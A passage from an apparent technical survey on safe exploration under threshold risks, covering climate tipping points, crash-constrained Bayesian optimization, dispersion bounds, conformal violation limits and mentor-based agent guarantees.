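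and if it doesn't rise, the chance is zero. Their main value for θ_max is 4.27°C above the level of 1900. Warming from 1 to 1.1°C then carries a 3% risk, and warming from 3 to 3.1°C carries an 8% risk, because each safe increase leaves fewer places where the threshold could be.

In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The size of the effect depended on the assumed range of thresholds. When the top of that range (θ_max) was 3°C, the highest tax for 2015 was $16.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with $14 in the main version and about $10 without tipping points. Lemoine and Traeger call such threshold distributions "guesstimates" and also model a planner who is especially averse to this kind of uncertainty. Even extreme aversion raised the 2015 tax by only 6% for tipping points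 of middling strength.

Staying at the current level is riskless only if the planner fully controls the quantity that has the threshold. When Lemoine and Traeger let temperature respond immediately to carbon dioxide, the best policy kept temperature constant for most of a century, at the highest level shown to be safe. In their full model, warming lags behind emissions, so the climate can cross a threshold even after carbon dioxide has stabilized.

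*Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) builds a similar delay into the hazard itself. In its climate example, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), higher temperatures cause environmental stress to accumulate, and the stress can trigger a catastrophe after the temperature has stopped rising. Similarly, a crane cable may hold 4 tonnes a hundred times and snap on the next lift, because it fails when accumulated wear reaches a threshold. An agent that records only the load would wrongly conclude that 4 tonnes will always be safe.

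The harm may also appear long after the threshold is crossed. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack and still have time to turn back before the ice breaks, but their planner gets no such warning. They define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred.

For the agent at 0.1, suppose the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 steps. The legacy is then 10% just after the agent arrives, 3.9% after 50 uneventful steps and 1.5% after 100. If crossing the limit counts as the catastrophe, the product of payoffs is still correct, but the agent can no longer tell whether it has survived so far.

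Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, reach a similar position by combining the two models. In their model, crossing an unknown tipping point raises the hazard rate, so survival suggests, but never proves, that the point has not yet been crossed.

Liski and Salanié prove that if the planner can do little to limit the damage, a higher legacy when exploration ends goes with a higher final level of Q. The catastrophe may be coming anyway, so the planner takes the benefits while they last instead of being more cautious.

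### What a smooth curve can justify

If the noise is new at every step, the smooth probability is a property of the hazard itself. Local generalization then holds with a constant of at most 0.8/σ for an optimal mentor, and the guarantee applies, though it may be too weak to be informative over any realistic run length.

A curve that describes ignorance of the limit can still be used to estimate average losses. If a company sends 1,000 robots on one trip each, and each has a 1% chance of crossing an unmeasured limit, the company should expect to lose 10 robots on average, whether they face separate limits or one shared limit. The curve also includes uncertainty that a single guess leaves out. A designer who plans as if the limit were certain to be 0.5 will treat 0.49 as perfectly safe. The curve is therefore useful for deciding whether a single risky trip is worthwhile, or how much to spend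 on measuring the limit.

A guarantee against catastrophe needs more than a correct average. The company loses an average of 10 robots whether the 1,000 robots share one limit or have separate limits. With a shared limit, it has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all of them. With separate limits, the chance of losing even 30 is less than one in a million.

Smooth curves also make small steps look harmless. For the fixed limit between 0 and 1, an agent that has safely reached 0.1 has only a 1.1% risk of catastrophe when it moves to 0.11. But a step of the same size from 0.98 to 0.99 has a 50% risk, and 90 such steps from 0.1 make catastrophe certain. Risk is proportional to step size only when averaged over possible limits. If the real limit is 0.105, the first step causes catastrophe, and shortening it from 0.01 to 0.006 would make no difference.

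What the mentor knows determines whether the mentor-based proof can legitimately average over possible limits. Suppose the mentor knows no more than the agent about where the limit is, and drives forward up to 0.3 wherever it is. With a radius of 0.05, the agent may drive forward up to 0.35. If both have survived at 0.3, this adds a risk of at most 0.05/0.7, or about 7%, however many times the agent does it, because returning to a position it has already survived carries no risk. This is a valid bound on the average risk, but if the limit is at 0.32, the agent can fall while the mentor stays safe.

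Now suppose the mentor knows the limit and drives forward up to it. The agent has seen the mentor drive forward at 0.50 and proposes to do the same at 0.51. Someone who knows only this would put the risk at 0.01/0.5, or 2%, which looks like a small loss over a small distance. But the agent's action differs from the mentor's only if the limit lies between 0.50 and 0.51, and then the agent is certain to fall.

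The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest loss that one mistake can cause. With this mentor, every mistake causes a loss of 1, however close the two positions are. Using 2% as the loss would count the rarity of mistakes twice, once in the number of mistakes and again in the loss from each. To apply the theorem to a fixed limit with an expert mentor, designers must therefore show that local generalization holds for each possible location of the limit, not just on average.

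## Methods that allow for jumps in risk

Some methods allow risk to jump, but each needs another assumption, such as a measurable cause of failure, jumps that occur only in scattered places, an accurate simulator or a known direction in which danger increases. Researchers designed many of these methods for errors that are harmful but survivable, so their guarantees are often too weak for catastrophes.

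### Learning a limit from crashes

Even when risk jumps, some quantity that determines it may change smoothly, as a crane cable stretches gradually before it snaps. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that such a quantity, g, varies smoothly with a robot's settings, and that a trial fails whenever g exceeds a limit c. Both g and c are unknown, and a failed trial returns no measurement beyond the fact that it failed.

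They fit a Gaussian process to g. A successful trial tells the model that g was below c and close to the measured value. A failed trial tells it only that g was at least c, with every higher value equally likely. The limit c is one of the model's adjustable parameters, and the algorithm picks the value that best fits the results and a prior assumption. The predicted chance of success with settings x is then

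Φ((c − ĝ(x))/u(x)),

where ĝ(x) is the model's estimate of g and u(x) is the standard deviation of that estimate. This curve is smooth because the model is unsure about g, but failure itself still begins at a sharp limit. For the next trial, the algorithm chooses the settings with the highest product of expected improvement and chance of success.

Marco and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot that was learning to jump. High jumps need a lot of current, and too much causes a voltage drop that shuts down all the motors, so the robot crashes. Here g was the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors, and the algorithm tuned four controller settings. In 50 trials, it ran into ten failures in one corner of the search space. Its best settings produced jumps of 0.784 m on average, compared with 0.65 m for the best hand-tuned jump on the same robot. (The paper reports an improvement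 of about 34%, which is correct only for height above the robot's resting position of 0.25 m.)

The model estimated the limit at 112.34 A, and the best jump used about 104.5 A. Failed trials returned no current measurement, so the experiment couldn't check this estimate directly. In simulated tests with a known limit, the estimates were off by about 5% of the range of g and were slightly too high on average, which is the dangerous direction. The method also needs crashes, because a series of successes is consistent with any limit above the highest measured value. Without a crash, only the prior assumption keeps the estimate from being far too high.

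In three simulated benchmarks, 21% to 31% of the trials of Marco and colleagues' method crashed. SafeOpt, which was given the limit, had no crashes on the one benchmark where the researchers could run it, but it never left its initial safe region. Marco and colleagues intend their method for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and it does not cap the number of crashes.

The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) also treats crash constraints and safe optimization as separate problems. It lists simpler ways to learn from crashes, such as giving every crash a fixed penalty, adding artificial data points based on pessimistic predictions, or training a classifier to recognize bad settings. It notes as a drawback that the approach of Marco and colleagues needs additional Gaussian process models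 and, in otherwise unconstrained problems, a different rule for choosing trials.

For an irreparable hazard, the crashes would have to happen somewhere harmless. For example, engineers can load sample cables until they snap, but they then have to assume that the cable on the crane is like the samples.

### Jumps that are spread out

Another approach allows payoffs to jump as long as the jumps aren't concentrated in one place. In *Learning Piecewise Lipschitz Functions in Changing Environments*, Balcan, Dick and Sharma (2020) consider a learner that picks a point in each of T rounds and then sees what every point would have earned. Each round has its own payoff function, which is Lipschitz with constant L except at its jumps.

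The functions are β-dispersed if, for every radius ε of at least T^(−β), no ball of radius ε contains jumps from more than about εT of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and β = 1/2, for example, at most about 100 functions may have a jump inside any given ball of radius 0.01.

A standard algorithm gives each point a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs and picks points at random in proportion to their weights. Under dispersion, points near the best one do almost as well in most rounds, so the learner doesn't have to find the best point exactly. In d dimensions, regret grows at most as √(dT) + T^(1−β), ignoring logarithms.

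Without dispersion or a similar condition, regret proportional to T is unavoidable in the worst case, even if every payoff function is piecewise constant. In one example, an adversary flips a coin in the first round to decide which half of the interval from 0 to 1 has a payoff of 1, and the rest has a payoff of 0. In each later round, the adversary splits the last winning interval in two and flips a coin again to choose the new one. The learner receives at most 1/2 per round on average, but any point that lies in every winning interval receives 1 each round, so regret is at least T/2. The jumps in this game get closer and closer together, which dispersion rules out.

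Balcan, Khodak and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Learn Non-Convex Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions*, prove that for some β-dispersed sequences every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about T^(1−β) over T rounds. With β = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the applications these papers study, such as tuning a clustering algorithm, this regret is lost accuracy. If each lost point were a fall from a platform, the same bound would correspond to about 100 falls, when the first would already end the run. A guarantee against catastrophe needs total regret to shrink as T grows, but this lower bound grows with T for any β below 1.

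Whether a hazard is dispersed depends on which quantity the learner chooses. Suppose the learner chooses a stopping point ρ for the platform robot, which drives forward whenever its position x is at most ρ. In each round, the payoff as a function of ρ can jump only at ρ = x, so the jumps are as spread out as the robot's positions. But if the learner chooses the position and the edge is fixed, every round's payoff jumps at the same place, which is the worst possible violation of dispersion.

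If the learner has only a few options, the jumps can be anywhere as long as no option lies exactly on one. In *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014) let an option's risk depend on the mean and variance of its losses, with possible jumps. They describe an option whose true mean and variance lie at a single point of high risk surrounded by zero risk. Estimates almost never hit that point exactly, so the option looks harmless and an optimistic algorithm keeps choosing it.

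The second algorithm assumes that every option is some distance e from the nearest jump. It first samples each option until its estimate is clearly on one side of that jump. With e = 0.1 and a million steps, the proof allows for about 450,000 samples per option. The learner has to sample the dangerous options too, which is impossible if one bad sample is fatal.

### How often situations come near a threshold

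A similar count shows that a small familiarity radius can do little by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, the hazard has k thresholds, and the situations are σ-smooth relative to the uniform distribution. Then the probability that a situation falls in a given interval is at most the interval's length divided by σ.

1. The points within distance r of one threshold form an interval at most 2r long. A situation falls there with a probability of at most 2r/σ.
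2. For k thresholds, the probability is at most 2kr/σ.
3. Over T steps, the expected number of situations within r of a threshold is at most 2krT/σ. Expected values add up even if the situations depend on each other.

The probability that at least one situation comes this close can't exceed the expected number of situations that do. With k and σ both equal to 1 and T equal to 10,000, that expected number is at most 20,000r, so for this bound to keep it below 0.01, r must be below 0.0000005.

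With such a small radius, stored cases rarely help. Each one makes an interval of length 2r familiar, so even 10,000 of them cover only 1% of the range. Summing the chance of a familiar situation over all steps gives an expected total of at most rT²/σ, which is 50 here. The agent therefore asks the mentor on at least 99.5% of steps on average.

| Radius r | Expected situations near the threshold (at most) | Expected steps without a question (at most) |
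|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | no useful limit |
| 0.0001 | 2 | no useful limit |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 50 |

A longer run doesn't improve the trade-off. If the designers tolerate an expected number p of situations near a threshold, they have to set r to pσ/(2kT). The expected share of steps on which the agent can act without asking is then at most p/(2k), regardless of T and σ. For one threshold and p = 0.01, this bound is 0.5%.

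The radius in the first row comes from the 2026 formula by Plaut and colleagues, applied to 10,000 steps in one dimension. The 200 situations are opportunities for an accident, but none of them can lead to one if the mentor's margin is wider than the radius. Widening the margin is therefore usually much better than shrinking the radius.

### Searching for cliffs in a simulator

Designers can also look for thresholds before anyone is at risk. They run a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and check whether the results form separate groups instead of a continuous range. This method assumes that the simulator has thresholds in the right places, rather than that risk changes smoothly.

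*Investigation of the Applicability of the System Reliability Analysis Method* (Ryzhov, Svitelman and colleagues, 2026) applied this to QUENCH-06, an experiment on a bundle of rods like those in a pressurized water reactor. The experiment recreated a severe accident that ends when water floods the uncovered core. When the researchers varied their simulation's inputs within measurement error, they found a cliff edge, with some runs ending in far more damage to the bundle and extensive melting.

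To find the cause, the researchers sorted the existing runs by outcome and calculated how strongly each uncertain input determined a run's group. For example, if the badly damaged runs all had unusual values of one input and ordinary values of the rest, that input is probably responsible. The split came mostly from uncertainty in the measurement of electric power, which agreed with the researchers' physical understanding of the test. Designers can therefore measure the power more accurately or keep it well away from the level where the outcome changes.

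Finding a cliff is useful, but not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. If 300 random runs all end well, the probability of a bad outcome could still be 1%, since 300 runs would miss a 1% outcome about 5% of the time. Lowering that bound to one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs without a bad outcome. Even then, the result would apply only to the simulator and the range of inputs the designers thought to vary.

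### Limiting the rate of violations

To use safe-set expansion methods such as SafeOpt, one must know how smooth the safety function is, which is hard to establish in practice. The review by Stenger and colleagues reports that most practical applications set the model's margins of error to a constant width, such as two or three standard deviations, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantees.

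Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust this width during the run instead. Online conformal prediction corrects a model's margins of error according to how often they have been wrong. Their method assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function. It needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, and feedback after each trial on whether the trial was safe. It works as follows:

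1. A Gaussian process estimates the safety of each setting. The algorithm subtracts β standard deviations from the estimate, and tries only settings that still come out safe or that were known to be safe from the start.
2. The algorithm keeps a score, which rises by η(1 − a) after a violation and falls by ηa after a safe trial. Here η is a step size and a is a target rate.
3. A higher score means a larger β and therefore more caution. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the settings known to be safe from the start remain.

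No violation can happen while the score is 1 or more, so the score stays below 1 + η(1 − a). If it starts at zero, the number of violations in T trials is therefore less than aT + 1/η + 1 − a. The algorithm sets a so that this limit equals αT, where α is the violation rate the user accepts. With 50 trials, α = 0.3 and η = 2, a is about 0.28 and the limit is 15 violations.

Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee for every positive α, but step 3 works only if a is positive, because otherwise the score would never fall after a safe trial. For a to be positive, αT must be greater than 1, so the user has to accept the possibility of at least one violation. This is unavoidable because, without any assumption about the safety function, any untried setting might be unsafe. The method therefore can't guarantee against a first irreparable error unless it tries only settings already known to be safe.

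In a simulated test, the researchers gave both methods a model that assumed the safety function was smoother than it really was. SafeOpt violated the limit on more than 30% of trials for a substantial part of the run, while the conformal method stayed below its 30% target throughout. With a correct model and a valid bound on smoothness, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible performance. The conformal method reached 84.5% while allowing violations on up to 10% of trials. Correct knowledge of smoothness thus let SafeOpt avoid all violations with little loss of performance. The conformal method is most useful when that knowledge is missing and errors are survivable, as in another experiment, where a violation was a film recommendation that the user rated below 4 out of 5.

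*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to safety relative to an established standard. In its example, a clinical trial tests new treatments for high blood pressure, and each patient should do at most slightly worse than under standard care. How the same patient would have done under standard care can't be observed, so the algorithm predicts an upper limit for that outcome from earlier patients' records. There is a small chance that this limit is too low, so the algorithm uses a stricter target for the violation rate to compensate.

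The prediction can be wrong if the earlier patients differed from the new ones, for example by being younger. Avery and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the records of patients who resemble the new ones. In their example, they tolerate violations for 1% of patients, or ten in a trial of 1,000. That may be acceptable for a slightly smaller drop in blood pressure, but not for a fatal reaction.

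### Buffers and a known direction of danger

Noisy safety feedback can make an unsafe trial look safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as a violation unless its reading clears the limit by a buffer. For 25 trials with Gaussian noise, a buffer of about 2.6 standard deviations gives at least a 90% chance of counting every violation.

Engineers also use buffers against "cliffs", the points where a physical system's behavior changes abruptly. In quantification of margins and uncertainties, they compare the distance to a cliff with the uncertainty about the design and its operating conditions. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (2014) illustrates the problem with two toy models, a spark that may ignite a gas mixture and a ductile material that fails when stretched. It notes that the earlier literature had set up the framework but had not applied it quantitatively to specific problems.

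On the loading platform, suppose the designers know the edge's position to within 3 cm, the robot can overshoot by 2 cm, and the familiarity radius is 5 cm. If all three can add up, the mentor must stop at least 10 cm before the estimated edge. The robot is then safe however sharply the risk jumps, as long as the limits on these errors are correct.

Knowing which direction is dangerous can help even more. Driving forward on the platform never becomes safer as the robot gets closer to the edge. So if the mentor drove forward at 0.93 m, doing so at 0.5 m is at least as safe, even though the two positions are far apart. The mentor's action doesn't show that driving forward is safe at 0.94 m, just 1 cm closer to the edge. The agent can therefore replace the familiarity check with a one-sided rule and act without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a situation at least as dangerous.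 This comparison isn't a metric, because it isn't symmetric. The rule needs no L or radius, and it remains valid when the risk jumps.

The rule also reduces the number of questions the agent asks. Suppose 10,000 positions arrive in random order, and the agent always proposes to drive forward. Among the positions where the mentor would drive forward, the agent asks only when a position is closer to the edge than all earlier ones. The i-th such position sets a new record with probability 1/i. Stopping is always safe, so once the mentor has stopped somewhere, the agent can stop at every position beyond it without asking, and here too it asks only at new records. On average, the agent asks at most about 18 questions in total, compared with at least 9,950 for the two-sided radius of 0.0000005. If the positions instead arrive in order from the safest to the most dangerous, the agent has to ask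 at every step until the mentor first stops.

The saving shrinks as more features matter, because the stored case has to be at least as dangerous as the new situation on every feature. With ten independent features, a random stored case meets this condition for a random new situation only one time in 1,024.

An agent without a mentor has to approach the limit itself, and assuming that risk is monotone then removes only part of the need for smoothness. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) assumes that risk never falls as one safety variable rises, such as the dose of a drug or the speed of a robot. The lowest setting is safe whatever the other variables are. For each combination of the other variables, the algorithm finds the highest setting whose upper confidence bound on risk is still within the limit. It then tests the combination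 with the greatest uncertainty.

With high probability, the algorithm takes only safe actions and finds nearly the whole boundary of the safe region. In ordinary safe-set expansion, an unsafe region can surround a safe one and make it unreachable. Here risk is monotone, so the agent can reach every safe point by starting from the lowest setting and moving up. But the proof assumes a known bound on smoothness, because a monotone risk can jump. If a dose of 10 mg is safe, then 5 mg is also safe, but 11 mg may not be.

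In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) separate safety from performance and require only the risk to be monotone. They also assume a smoothness bound and a minimum rate at which the risk rises. If measurements are accurate to 0.01 and risk rises by only 0.1 per unit of the safety variable, the agent can't locate the limit to better than about 0.1 units. A steeper rise makes the limit easier to locate, but it also makes approaching the limit more dangerous.

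*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) describes a related difficulty in proving that an option is not the best. The learner needs an upper bound on how well the option could perform at a safe setting. Safe trials alone can't provide this bound, even assuming monotonicity and smoothness, so the algorithm may exceed the safety limit by a small amount that the user chooses. Designers can make this harmless by setting the algorithm's limit that far below the real one, but only if they know the real limit.

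Getting the direction wrong is worse than choosing a poor radius, because the one-sided rule applies at any distance. For example, at the bank that reviews only transfers above $10,000, smaller transfers are the dangerous ones. Larger transfers seem riskier, so an agent might assume that risk rises with the amount and treat a safe transfer of $50,000 as proof that every smaller one is safe.
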